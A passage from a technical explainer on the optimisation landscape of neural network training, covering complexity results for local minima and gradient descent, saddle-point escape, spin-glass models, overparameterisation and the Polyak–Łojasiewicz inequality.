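This value is negative whenever s is greater than k, no matter how small t is. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus implies the converse, so the origin is a local minimum exactly when the network has no group of more than k points with no links between them. Deciding whether such a group exists is NP-hard.

Hessians with zero eigenvalues are not rare in machine learning. The toy network's loss has such a Hessian at every point on the curve ab = 1. The check is still easy there because the loss is zero and can't go lower.

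Some local minima are hard to recognise, and finding any local minimum at all can also be hard. Ahmadi and Zhang proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a local minimum of a quadratic function over a polytope, a bounded region defined by linear inequalities. This answered a question Pardalos and Vavasis posed in 1992. Under the same assumption, no such algorithm can even guarantee a point within a distance of cⁿ of a local minimum, for any constant c, where n is the number of variables. With c = 2 and a hundred variables, that distance is more than 10³⁰.

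Even finding a point within cⁿ of a local minimum can be hard, because the polytope is larger than that. The proof uses the same function with xᵢ in place of uᵢ², over non-negative values of x that add up to at most about 3cⁿ√n. Let k = r − ½. If the network has no group of r mutually unlinked points, the only local minimum is the origin. If it has such a group, every local minimum is on the far face of the polytope, at least 3cⁿ from the origin. No point is within cⁿ of both the origin and that face, so anyone who found a point within cⁿ of a local minimum could tell whether the group exists.

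Without constraints, the problem becomes hard at degree four. *Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* shows that a computer can check in polynomial time whether a point is a local minimum of a cubic, and can find a local minimum by solving a series of semidefinite programs, which are convex. Yet deciding whether a cubic has any stationary point is strongly NP-hard. Neither result conflicts with the descent lemma, because a cubic falls without limit in some direction, so Δ is infinite.

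A stationary point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue is a useful target for local search. This condition is stronger than having a small gradient but weaker than being a local minimum. Checking whether a given point meets it takes polynomial time for polynomials of any degree, and the next section explains how gradient descent can get close to such points.

### Gradient descent at extreme precision

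Gradient descent on a bounded region always has a stopping point, possibly on the boundary with the downhill direction leading out of the region. Checking a proposed stopping point is easy. A search problem that always has a solution, and whose solutions are easy to check, cannot be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which would mean that every "no" answer to an NP problem also had a short proof. Most complexity theorists doubt this, so they classify such problems by the reason a solution must exist.

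Problems in the class PLS have solutions because a series of improvements has to end, while those in PPAD have solutions because a path has to end. The PPAD path runs through an enormous but finite network in which each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. A path that starts at a point with no arrow in can never return to a point it has already visited, so it must stop. Neither argument provides a fast algorithm, since the series or the path may be exponentially long.

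Gradient descent belongs to both classes, because each step is an improvement and a stopping point is a fixed point, which is the kind of solution that PPAD captures. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, proved that finding a stopping point is as hard as any other problem that belongs to both, even for a function of two variables between 0 and 1. Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou had defined a class called CLS, for continuous local search, and conjectured that it was smaller than the overlap of the other two. The theorem implies that they are the same:

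CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS

A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would be surprising, because we could use it to solve at least one of any two instances where one comes from a PPAD-complete problem and the other from a PLS-complete problem.

The hardness result is consistent with the bound of 2LΔ/ε² steps because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. Writing ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes only about a hundred bits, but 1/ε² is then 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The hardness result depends on precision this high. If ε is 0.01, gradient descent is a polynomial-time algorithm, as Fearnley and colleagues point out. Other methods can reach even 2⁻¹⁰⁰ quickly for convex functions, so the theorem does identify a difference between convex and non-convex problems, but at a precision that neural network training never needs.

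### Training a small network

None of these hard functions came from a neural network, but training even a tiny network can be hard, as Blum and Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988). Their network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, which feed two hidden nodes, which feed one output node. Each node gives one of two outputs, depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The problem is to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds classifies every training example correctly.

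The proof starts from set splitting, an NP-complete problem where the goal is to divide a set into two parts so that no subset on a given list lies entirely in one part. Suppose the set is {1, 2, 3} and the list contains {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Each element becomes a negative example with a single 1, so the negative examples are 100, 010 and 001. Each listed subset becomes a positive example with 1s in the places of its members, which gives 110 and 011. The input 000 is also positive.

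Each hidden node defines a plane that divides the inputs into two groups. Assume for the moment that the output is positive only for inputs on the same side of both planes as 000. Each negative example must then be separated from 000 by at least one plane, and that plane determines which of two parts its element goes in. If the same plane separated both 100 and 010 from 000, it would also separate their sum, 110, which has to be positive. Elements 1 and 2 therefore can't be in the same part, and likewise no subset on the list can lie entirely in one part.

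In the other direction, a valid split gives suitable planes. Putting 2 in one part and 1 and 3 in the other gives

3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ = −½
−x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ = −½

The first plane cuts off 010, the second cuts off 100 and 001, and all the positive examples stay on the same side as 000. The full proof adds three inputs and six examples to rule out every other way for the output node to combine the planes.

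Threshold nodes change their output in jumps, so gradient descent can't train this network directly. Most hardness results since then concern ReLU nodes, which output max(0, t) for a weighted sum t. Finding the weights with the lowest squared loss is NP-hard for these too, even with no hidden nodes, according to earlier results surveyed in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2023).

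Brand and colleagues also found a large class of exceptions. If the network's size is fixed and each hidden node feeds at most one other node, an algorithm can find the best weights in time polynomial in the number of examples. It can try every pattern of which nodes output zero on which examples. Within one pattern, each ReLU is linear on each example, and because each hidden node has only one outgoing weight, the size of that weight can be absorbed into the incoming ones. Finding the best weights for that pattern is then a convex problem.

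A polynomial running time can still be impractical here, because a single node with 10 inputs can divide 1,000 examples in about 5 × 10²³ ways, and the exponent grows with the number of inputs. For a single node, the running time matches a lower bound that Froese and colleagues proved in 2022 assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis is unproven, and if it is false, a much faster algorithm may exist.

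The difficulty of training a network also depends on the precision of its weights. If weights can be any real numbers, training a network with even one hidden layer is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial inequalities has a solution, which is probably harder than anything in NP. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) instead limits the weights to a polynomial number of bits. Training ReLU networks of any depth is then NP-complete, and computing an exact gradient takes polynomial time.

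The results are much worse for deep networks whose nodes compute a polynomial such as t². Training these networks and computing a chosen bit of their exact gradient are both #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. They are hard because the numbers become so long. Squaring a number roughly doubles its digits, so starting from 3 and squaring thirty times gives a number with about 512 million digits. The cheap gradient principle still holds, but it limits only the number of arithmetic operations, however long the numbers are. Real hardware rounds every number to a fixed length, and Doron-Arad and Mossel note that evaluating the network and its gradient then takes polynomial time again.

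### How far the hardness results reach

A proof that training is hard only needs some data sets to be hard. Blum and Rivest's examples encode a set-splitting puzzle. There is no obvious reason why the labels on a collection of photographs would do the same, so it is plausible that they don't, but this hasn't been proved. NP-hard problems also have more than a few hard instances. Ahmadi and Zhang note that any fast heuristic for finding local minima of quadratic programs must fail on a "significant portion" of instances. But this refers to all possible quadratic programs, and the ones that arise in practice may be quite unlike most of them.

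The network in these theorems is also fixed in advance, and changing it can remove the difficulty. One of Blum and Rivest's hard networks gives a positive output when exactly one of its two hidden nodes is active. Whether that happens depends on the sign of the product of two weighted sums, which is a quadratic function of the inputs. A single threshold node can therefore compute the same function if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and linear programming can find its weights in polynomial time. For a network with 100 inputs, this adds 4,950 more.

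Adding connections can also make training tractable. When every node outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, training is intractable for some patterns of connections, but if each layer connects fully to the next, the problem reduces to a form of linear regression with an explicit solution. For ReLU networks of any fixed size, Brand and colleagues show how to build a larger network of the same depth that can compute everything the original can and can be trained optimally in polynomial time.

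Finding the best architecture is also hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, 2026) proves that computing the smallest number of hidden nodes needed to approximate a given function to a given accuracy is NP-hard. But practitioners don't need the smallest network, and they usually choose one far larger than necessary. A later section explains why the extra size helps.

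Most of the theorems also require an exact optimum or a perfect fit to the data. Practitioners would accept much less, but a weaker requirement doesn't always make the worst case easier. Stephen Judd, whose work Blum and Rivest extended, proved that training remains NP-complete even if the network only has to get two thirds of the examples right. However, Judd's networks were irregular, and he constructed them together with their data.

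### One network, two kinds of data

In *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs* (2017), Alon Brutzkus and Amir Globerson study a convolutional network with a single filter, which is a set of weights w shared across parts of the input. The network divides each input into k non-overlapping patches, applies a ReLU node with weights w to each patch, and averages the results. They prove that training this network is NP-complete for arbitrary inputs. But if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and the labels come from a network of the same form with a true filter w\*, gradient descent reaches the global minimum in polynomial time.

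A formula for the loss, averaged over all Gaussian inputs, helps explain why. Suppose that w\* has length 1 and that w has length r and makes an angle θ with it. The average squared loss is

(1/k)[½r² + ½ − (r/π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)] + ((k − 1)/k)(r − 1)²/(2π)

Only the bracket depends on the angle, and the derivative of the loss with respect to θ is r(π − θ) sin θ/(πk). This is positive for every angle strictly between 0 and π, so gradient descent turns the filter towards the true one unless it points exactly the opposite way. In that direction the derivative is zero and the loss has a saddle point at r = (k − 1)/(k − 1 + π), or about 0.74 for ten patches, but a random starting filter has zero probability of pointing there.

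The theorem depends heavily on the assumptions that the inputs are Gaussian and that a small convolutional network produced the labels. Neither is true of photographs. The theorem shows that a network can be easy to train on suitable data even though training it is NP-complete in general, but it doesn't show that real data are suitable.

A small change to the network brings back spurious local minima, even with Gaussian inputs. *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN* (Simon Du and colleagues, 2018) replaces the plain average with a weighted sum and trains the weights *a* along with the filter. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ is now proportional to the inner product of *a* and the true output weights *a*\*. If it is negative, gradient descent turns the filter away from the true one. Training may or may not correct the output weights before the filter has turned too far.

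For example, with two patches and a\* = (1, −1), the network has a local minimum at w = −w\* and a ≈ (−0.467, 0.467), where the average squared loss is about 0.53. Always outputting 0 would give a loss of 0.68, and the true weights give 0. Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start reaches the global minimum with at least some constant probability, and that it can also end at the spurious minimum with constant probability. Since the lowest possible loss is known to be zero, a failed run is easy to recognise, and one can then start again from new random weights. If a quarter of runs succeeded, the chance of twenty failures in a row would be about 0.3 per cent.

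## How gradient descent gets past saddle points

A saddle point is less of an obstacle to gradient descent than a spurious local minimum, because the loss falls in at least one direction from a saddle. If most of the bad stationary points of a training loss are saddles, gradient descent can get past most of them.

### Why saddle points might outnumber minima

A stationary point is a local minimum if the loss curves upwards along every eigenvector of the Hessian. If a fair coin decided the sign of each of the n curvatures, all of them would be positive with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1 in 4 for two parameters, 1 in 1,024 for ten and about 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred. Nearly all the other stationary points would be saddles.

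In a symmetric matrix of Gaussian random numbers, half the eigenvalues are positive on average, but they repel one another, so two are rarely very close together. For all of them to be positive, they must fit into half their usual range, which is very unlikely. Both eigenvalues of a 2 × 2 matrix are positive only about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if their signs were independent. For large n × n matrices, Dean and Majumdar calculated in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* that the probability of all n being positive falls roughly as exp(−0.275n²), which is about 10⁻¹¹⁹³ for n = 100.

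Bray and Dean (2006) explain in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* that the random-matrix estimate is too extreme for the stationary points of a random function. They studied smooth functions whose values at different points are correlated Gaussian random numbers. At a stationary point, the eigenvalues can all shift up or down together without being squeezed. Such a shift is much more likely than squeezing them, and local minima make up roughly e⁻ⁿ of all stationary points, which is closer to the coin-flip estimate than to the random-matrix one.

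The shift depends on the function's value. Where the value is high, the eigenvalues shift down and more of them are negative. According to Bray and Dean's formulas, at a typical stationary point with the average value, the function curves downward in half of all directions. Halfway from the average down to a threshold value, the share is about 20 per cent, and nine tenths of the way down it is about 2 per cent. Below the threshold, typical stationary points are minima. If training losses were like this, gradient descent would nearly always have a way down from a point with a high loss.

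Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, tested this on small networks trained on 10 × 10 versions of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They found stationary points with Newton's method, which divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue reverses the step, so the method climbs towards a saddle. When they plotted the loss at each stationary point against the share of negative eigenvalues, the points lay close to a rising curve, as the theory predicts. However, the eigenvalues did not form the predicted semicircle, and many were close to zero. The sample was also not random, because many searches started from weights reached during training.

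### Neural networks as spin glasses

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues tried to derive this pattern from the structure of a network. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input value multiplied by every weight along the path, or nothing if one of its nodes outputs zero. Choromanska and colleagues replaced the input values with independent Gaussian random numbers, one per path, and assumed that every path is equally likely to be active. They also assumed that many weights are redundant, that the distinct ones are spread evenly through the network, and that the sum of the squared weights is fixed. Under these assumptions, the loss has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physics model of magnets with irregularly aligned atoms.

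Mathematicians had already worked out where the stationary points of a large spin glass lie. Those with only a few downhill directions are all in a narrow band just above the global minimum. The bottom of the band contains only local minima. Higher up, saddles with one downhill direction appear, then saddles with two, and so on. Above the band, almost every stationary point has many downhill directions. Reaching the global minimum from elsewhere in the band would take exponentially long, but the global minimum is only slightly lower.

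To compare the model with real training, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of several sizes on downscaled MNIST digits. For the smaller sizes, they computed the Hessian at the end of training. At most about 1 per cent of its eigenvalues were negative, so SGD had not stopped at saddles with many downhill directions. This agrees with the model but is weak evidence for it, since any landscape with escapable saddles would give the same result.

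The main objection to modelling the loss as a random function is that a real network's loss is not random. A network with 100 inputs, 25 hidden nodes and one output has 2,500 paths but only 100 input values, so treating the paths as independent discards most of the structure. The labels also drop out of the derivation, except for their effect on a constant. The model therefore has the same landscape for correctly labelled digits as for randomly labelled ones, so it can't explain why one task is easier to learn than the other.

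Networks do have many saddle points, but often for more specific reasons than chance. For example, if two hidden nodes have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, although the loss might fall if they became different. Dauphin and colleagues cite work from the 1990s in which networks spent a long time on a plateau of this kind before their nodes specialised. (A parity target creates saddles for another reason, which a later section explains.)

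Researchers have mostly stopped trying to derive networks from spin glasses. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work uses spin glasses as a simple setting for studying gradient descent. Huang and Deng write in their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), that the assumptions of independence and redundancy "remain unverified for practical architectures".

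Statistical physicists can now analyse some losses that, like real training losses, are sums over data. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, study phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a hidden vector from measurements that omit the sign. As the number of measurements per unknown grows, the typical local minimum becomes a saddle whose downhill direction points towards the hidden vector. In simulations with 512 unknowns, gradient descent from a random start began to succeed at about the ratio of measurements to unknowns where the theory predicts this change. The theory's upper bound on the number of local minima can still be exponentially large at that ratio, so gradient descent may not need a landscape free of bad minima to succeed.

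### Strict and degenerate saddle points

How quickly gradient descent leaves a saddle depends on how the loss curves downwards. At a strict saddle, the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero, the saddle is degenerate, and the loss falls more slowly than a quadratic.

The simplest strict saddle is at the origin of f(x, y) = x² − y². The gradient is (2x, −2y), so with a step size of 0.1 each step multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. Starting from (1, 0.000001), gradient descent first heads almost straight for the saddle. By step 11 the loss has dropped from 1 to less than 0.01, and it stays within 0.01 of zero until step 63. Training might look converged during this time, even though y is still growing by 20 per cent per step. It passes 1 at step 76. Because the growth is exponential, starting with y a million times smaller, at 10⁻¹², only doubles the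 time it takes to pass 1, to 152 steps.

If y⁴ replaces y², the function becomes f(x, y) = x² − y⁴, and its Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and 0. Each step now adds 0.4y³ to y. From the same starting point, the first step adds only 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, and reaching y = 1 takes about 1.25 × 10¹² steps, or roughly 40,000 years at one step per second. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, y would never change, because the computer would round the increase away.

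Curvature information can speed up escape from a strict saddle. Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing the gradient along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the absolute value of the corresponding eigenvalue. This keeps the scaling of Newton's method without reversing the step along directions of negative curvature. On x² − y², a full step of this saddle-free Newton method sets x to zero and doubles y, so the escape takes 20 steps instead of 76.

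An approximate version of the saddle-free method also helped train a seven-layer network that compresses and reconstructs MNIST digits. SGD had stalled at an error of 1.0, and switching methods lowered it to 0.57, beating the previous record of 0.69. This suggests that SGD had been near a saddle but doesn't prove it, because rescaling the gradient would also speed up progress along a long, nearly flat valley. SGD also stalled on a small recurrent network, and there the saddle-free method helped much more than a damped Newton method did, which is better evidence that negative curvature mattered.

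### Random starting points

Gradient descent on x² − y² converges to the saddle if y is exactly zero at the start. But the line y = 0 has no area, so a random starting point has zero probability of being on it. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, generalized this result to functions with continuous second derivatives and an L-Lipschitz gradient. If the step size is below 1/L and the starting point comes from any continuous probability distribution, gradient descent converges to a given strict saddle with probability zero.

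The first part of the proof covers a small region around the saddle. There, each step multiplies the distance along each eigenvector by roughly 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue, so the distance grows when λ is negative. Only points with essentially no component in these downhill directions can stay near the saddle. If the function isn't quadratic, the surface these points form can be curved instead of flat, but it still has fewer dimensions than the whole space, so its volume is zero.

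Only a negligible set of distant points can end up on that surface. If two different points landed on the same spot after one step, their gradients would have to differ by 1/η times the distance between them, which is impossible because 1/η is greater than L. Each step can therefore be run backwards, and doing so turns a set of zero volume into another set of zero volume. The points that reach the surface after one step, two steps and so on form a countable collection of such sets, so together they also have zero volume.

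For the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², the bad starting points near the saddle are those with b = −a. This loss has no finite L over the whole plane, so the theorem does not directly apply. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2016) proves a version that needs a finite L only within a convex region that gradient descent never leaves. This version also covers saddles that form continuous lines or surfaces, which are common in networks because of their symmetries.

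The theorem can fail for degenerate saddles. The function f(x) = x³ has zero gradient at the origin but keeps decreasing to the left of it. Gradient descent with small steps converges to the origin from any moderate positive starting point, so about half of the starting points near the origin fail to escape it. Lee and colleagues note that some restriction like strictness is necessary because of Murty and Kabadi's hardness result, which concerns quartics with a zero Hessian at the point in question.

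### Small perturbations

The theorem of Lee and colleagues does not limit how long gradient descent can take to escape a saddle point. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, obtained a limit by slightly changing the method. When the gradient becomes very small and the method has not made a random move recently, it moves to a random point in a small ball around the current one, then continues with ordinary gradient descent.

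Suppose that the Hessian also changes at a limited rate, ρ, and let Δ again be the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Apart from a constant factor, perturbed gradient descent then needs at most

(LΔ/ε²) log⁴(nLΔ/(ε²δ))

steps to find a point where the gradient has length ε or less and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −√(ρε). It does so with probability at least 1 − δ. If ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, for example, no eigenvalue is below −0.1. When all the saddles are strict by a sufficient margin, any such point is close to a local minimum.

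The first factor is the same as in the bound for finding a small gradient, so avoiding saddles adds only the logarithmic factor. With L = 10, Δ = 2, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, increasing the number of parameters from a thousand to a billion makes the bound about six times larger. But the logarithmic factor for a billion parameters is about two million, so the formula is more useful for showing how the time grows than for predicting it.

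The number of parameters matters so little because the region from which escape is slow is very thin. If two points in the ball differ only along the most downhill direction, gradient descent increases the gap between them exponentially, so they can't both remain near the saddle. The slow region must therefore be thin in that direction, and a random point in the ball is unlikely to be inside it. In a ball of radius r in n dimensions, a random point's distance from the centre along any one direction is typically about r/√n. With a million parameters and a radius of 0.001, that distance is about 0.000001. If the curvature is the same as in x² − y², escape takes about 76 steps again.

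### A case where gradient descent takes exponential time

Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) showed in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* that ordinary gradient descent has no such guarantee. They constructed a smooth function of d variables in which gradient descent passes d strict saddles in a row before it reaches a local minimum. Each saddle has one downhill direction, along a different variable. While gradient descent escapes the first saddle, the other variables shrink, including the one it needs to escape the second. It therefore arrives at the second saddle much closer to the path that leads straight into it, and takes longer to escape. The delay gives the remaining variables more time to shrink.

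Suppose every variable starts at 0.5 and has to reach 1 before gradient descent can leave its saddle. As before, each variable is multiplied by 0.8 per step until gradient descent reaches its saddle, and by 1.2 per step while it is there. If we ignore the stretches between saddles, it takes 4 steps to pass the first saddle, 178 to pass five, about 10,000 to pass ten and nearly 30 million to pass twenty. If a perturbation restored each variable to about 0.000001 when gradient descent reached its saddle, each escape would take about 76 steps, and twenty would take about 1,500.

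Du and colleagues constructed a function with a chain of saddle points and proved that gradient descent from a random starting point in a cube needs, with probability 1, a number of steps exponential in the dimension d. Perturbed gradient descent almost always needs only a polynomial number. The function is artificial, with its minima outside the starting cube, and nobody has shown that training losses contain such a chain of saddles. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, gives another slow case with only two variables.

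The noise in SGD can act as the perturbation only if it covers every direction, or at least the downhill ones, and Lee and colleagues point out that it often doesn't. In the two-weight network, for instance, the loss on an input x with label y is (abx − y)², and its gradient is a multiple of (b, a). When b = −a, that gradient points along the line b = −a whatever x and y are, so SGD that starts on this line stays on it, however noisy the gradients are. Du and colleagues expect that SGD, like gradient descent, can take exponential time in the worst case.

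### Losses with no spurious minima

A method that escapes every saddle may still end at a local minimum that isn't global. But if every saddle of the loss is strict and every local minimum is global, escaping the saddles leads to a global minimum.

Matrix factorisation is a standard example. The goal is to write a known symmetric matrix M as UUᵀ, where U is a matrix with few columns, by minimising

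f(U) = ½‖UUᵀ − M‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose that M is the 2 × 2 matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and that U is a single column (u₁, u₂). The stationary points are the origin, (±2, 0) and (0, ±1). At (±2, 0), the loss is 0.5, the lowest a single column can achieve, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 16 and 6. At (0, ±1), where U has captured the smaller part of M instead of the larger one, the loss is 8 and the eigenvalues are −6 and 4. These points are strict saddles, and the downhill direction is the one in which U starts to capture the larger part. The origin is a local maximum.

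Jin and colleagues proved that if the number of columns in U equals the rank of M, every local minimum is global and every other stationary point has a direction of negative curvature. Perturbed gradient descent therefore finds a correct factorisation from any starting point, even the origin, where the gradient is zero. The University of Washington lecture slides *Non-convex Optimization Landscape* list other problems with the same two properties, including matrix completion (filling in the missing entries of a table) and training a two-layer network whose nodes square their inputs.

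Deep linear networks trained with the squared loss have one of the two properties, which is that they have no spurious local minima. Each node outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. It can't compute anything that a single matrix couldn't, but its loss is not convex because the weights multiply one another. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved the property for one hidden layer in 1989, and Kenji Kawaguchi extended the result to any depth in 2016. Huang and Deng point out that it does not carry over to cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers and language models use.

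### How depth creates degenerate saddles

With one hidden layer, all the saddles of a linear network are strict. With two or more, some can be degenerate. Consider a chain of k weights that multiply a single input. If it is trained to return 1 when the input is 1, the squared loss is

(w₁w₂…wₖ − 1)² = 1 − 2w₁w₂…wₖ + (w₁w₂…wₖ)²

When k = 2, this is the two-weight network, and the quadratic middle term, −2w₁w₂, makes the origin a strict saddle. When k = 3, the middle term is −2w₁w₂w₃, whose second derivatives are all zero at the origin, so the Hessian is zero and the saddle is degenerate. In general, the loss near the origin falls only in proportion to the k-th power of the weights' size.

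Some saddles of the longer chain are strict. When k = 3, every point with w₁ = w₂ = 0 is stationary, and these points form a line of saddles. At w₃ = 0.5, the Hessian has eigenvalues 1, −1 and 0, and the negative eigenvalue makes that saddle strict. The Hessian has a negative eigenvalue everywhere on the line except at w₃ = 0.

The table gives the approximate number of steps for all the weights to reach 0.5, with a step size of 0.1 and the same starting value for each weight.

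| Weights in the chain | Starting at 0.1 | Starting at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 73 |
| 3 | 40 | 5 million |
| 4 | 240 | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 60 million | 6 × 10⁴⁷ |

Starting very close to the origin barely slows gradient descent with two weights but slows it drastically with four. With ten weights, even a start at 0.1 is too slow to be practical. The theorems of Lee and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues don't guarantee escape from the origin when the chain has three or more weights. A small perturbation doesn't help much, because the gradient is still tiny at nearby points. Starting further away does help, and a later section describes how practitioners choose the starting weights of deep networks.

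Networks with non-linear nodes usually lack the other property too. According to the University of Washington slides, networks with almost any non-linearity can have many bad local minima, even if the inputs are Gaussian and a network of the same form produced the labels.

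## Why large networks rarely get stuck at bad minima

How often gradient descent ends at a bad minimum depends heavily on network size. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied networks that add up the outputs of their ReLU nodes. A fixed "teacher" network with k nodes labels Gaussian inputs, and a "student" network learns to reproduce the labels. The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. A student with k nodes can reach a loss of zero by copying these vectors.

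Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of student and teacher sizes up to 20 nodes, with new random starting weights each time. Students with fewer than six nodes always seemed to reach a global minimum. When the student and teacher were the same size and had six or more nodes, some runs stopped at spurious local minima, and the share of these runs rose with size, apparently towards 100 per cent. Failures were easy to tell from successes because no run ended with a loss between 0.001 and 0.01. Far fewer runs failed when the student had one more node than the teacher, and none failed when it had two more.

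Safran and Shamir checked the stopping points with high-precision arithmetic, because a small gradient alone doesn't prove that a minimum is nearby. The loss was well above zero, the gradient was tiny and every eigenvalue of the Hessian was clearly positive, which together imply that a spurious minimum lies within 0.000002 of the point. This proves that spurious minima exist when the student and teacher both have k nodes, for every k from 6 to 20, and in several cases where the student has one extra node, such as a nine-node student with an eight-node teacher.

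### How an extra node helps

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explain part of this effect. If a student is at a spurious minimum, replacing one of its nodes, with weights w, by two nodes with weights w/2 each leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero. But the student can now move in a way it couldn't before, by adding a small vector u to the weights of one new node and subtracting it from those of the other.

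These two changes cancel for most inputs, but close to the boundary where the original node switches on, the pair outputs slightly more than the single node did. If the student's output was too low along the right part of that boundary, this extra output reduces the loss, so the local minimum has become a saddle point.

Safran and colleagues proved that at least one node can be split in this way if the lengths of the student's weight vectors sum to at most k. They then ran gradient descent 500 times at each size from 6 to 100 nodes. Every minimum they found met the condition, and splitting any of its nodes would have produced a saddle. However, the theorem covers only the points that splitting creates, and the larger network can have other spurious minima, as the nine-node student does.

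### Counting equations

There is also a more general reason why surplus parameters help. Fitting n training examples exactly means solving n equations, one per example, and the unknowns are the p parameters. Let eᵢ be the error on example i and gᵢ the gradient of the network's output on that example. For the squared loss L = ½Σeᵢ², the gradient is

∇L = Σ eᵢgᵢ

At a stationary point this sum is zero. If the vectors gᵢ are linearly independent, the sum can be zero only when every error is zero, so the point is a global minimum. A spurious minimum can therefore exist only where the gᵢ are dependent.

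A network with p parameters and n training examples has n output gradients, one for each example. If p is less than n, these gradients are always linearly dependent. If p is at least n, dependence requires about p − n + 1 separate conditions to hold at once, according to Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*. The two-weight network from earlier sections, which outputs ab when its input is 1, has two parameters and one example. Its only output gradient is (b, a), and a single gradient is dependent only if it is zero. This happens only at the saddle, where both weights are zero. With 10,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, dependence requires about 9,001 conditions.

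This count is only a rough guide, because the structure of a network can make dependence more common. For instance, a ReLU node that outputs zero on every example contributes nothing to any gᵢ. Even if bad points take up no volume, gradient descent may converge to one of them from a large region. A convergence proof therefore has to show that the gᵢ stay well away from dependence throughout training.

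### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

Most such proofs use a condition named after Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz. A function f with lowest value f\* satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality if, for some constant μ > 0,

½‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ μ(f(w) − f\*)

The gradient can then be small only if the loss is close to its lowest value, so every stationary point is a global minimum. The loss doesn't have to be convex, and it can have many global minima.

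Fast convergence follows from the descent lemma. If the gradient is L-Lipschitz, a step of size 1/L lowers the function by at least ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L). By the PL inequality, this is at least (μ/L)(f(w) − f\*), so

f(w_new) − f\* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(f(w) − f\*)

Each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining loss, which is called linear convergence. If μ/L is 0.01, for example, reducing the remaining loss by a factor of a million takes at most about 1,400 steps. Xu, Min and colleagues (2025) note in *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* that no better rate holds for every function with the same μ and L.

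A standard non-convex example is

f(x) = x² + 3 sin² x

The function x² + 3 sin² x has slope 2x + 3 sin 2x and curvature 2 + 6 cos 2x, which is negative between about x = 0.96 and x = 2.19. Its global minimum is 0, at x = 0. Any other stationary point would have to satisfy sin 2x = −2x/3. For positive x, the sine doesn't become negative until 2x passes π, and by then the right-hand side is already below −1, so there is no solution. By symmetry, there is none for negative x either.

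The PL inequality is tightest near x = 2.2, where the slope is about 1.545 and the value is 6.80. Half the squared slope divided by the value is about 0.1755 there, so μ = 0.175 works everywhere. The largest curvature is 8, so with a step size of 1/8 each step removes at least 2.2 per cent of the loss. Starting from x = 3, this guarantees a loss below 10⁻¹⁰ within about 1,140 steps. Gradient descent actually takes nine steps, passing through the region of negative curvature. Replacing 3 with 5 in the formula gives the function a spurious local minimum near x = 2.45, so no positive μ works.

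### The tangent kernel

For a network with the squared loss, μ comes from the output gradients gᵢ. The tangent kernel K is the n × n matrix whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of gᵢ and gⱼ. It measures how much a small step that corrects the output on example j also changes the output on example i. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, then

‖∇L‖² = Σ eᵢeⱼKᵢⱼ ≥ λ Σ eᵢ² = 2λL

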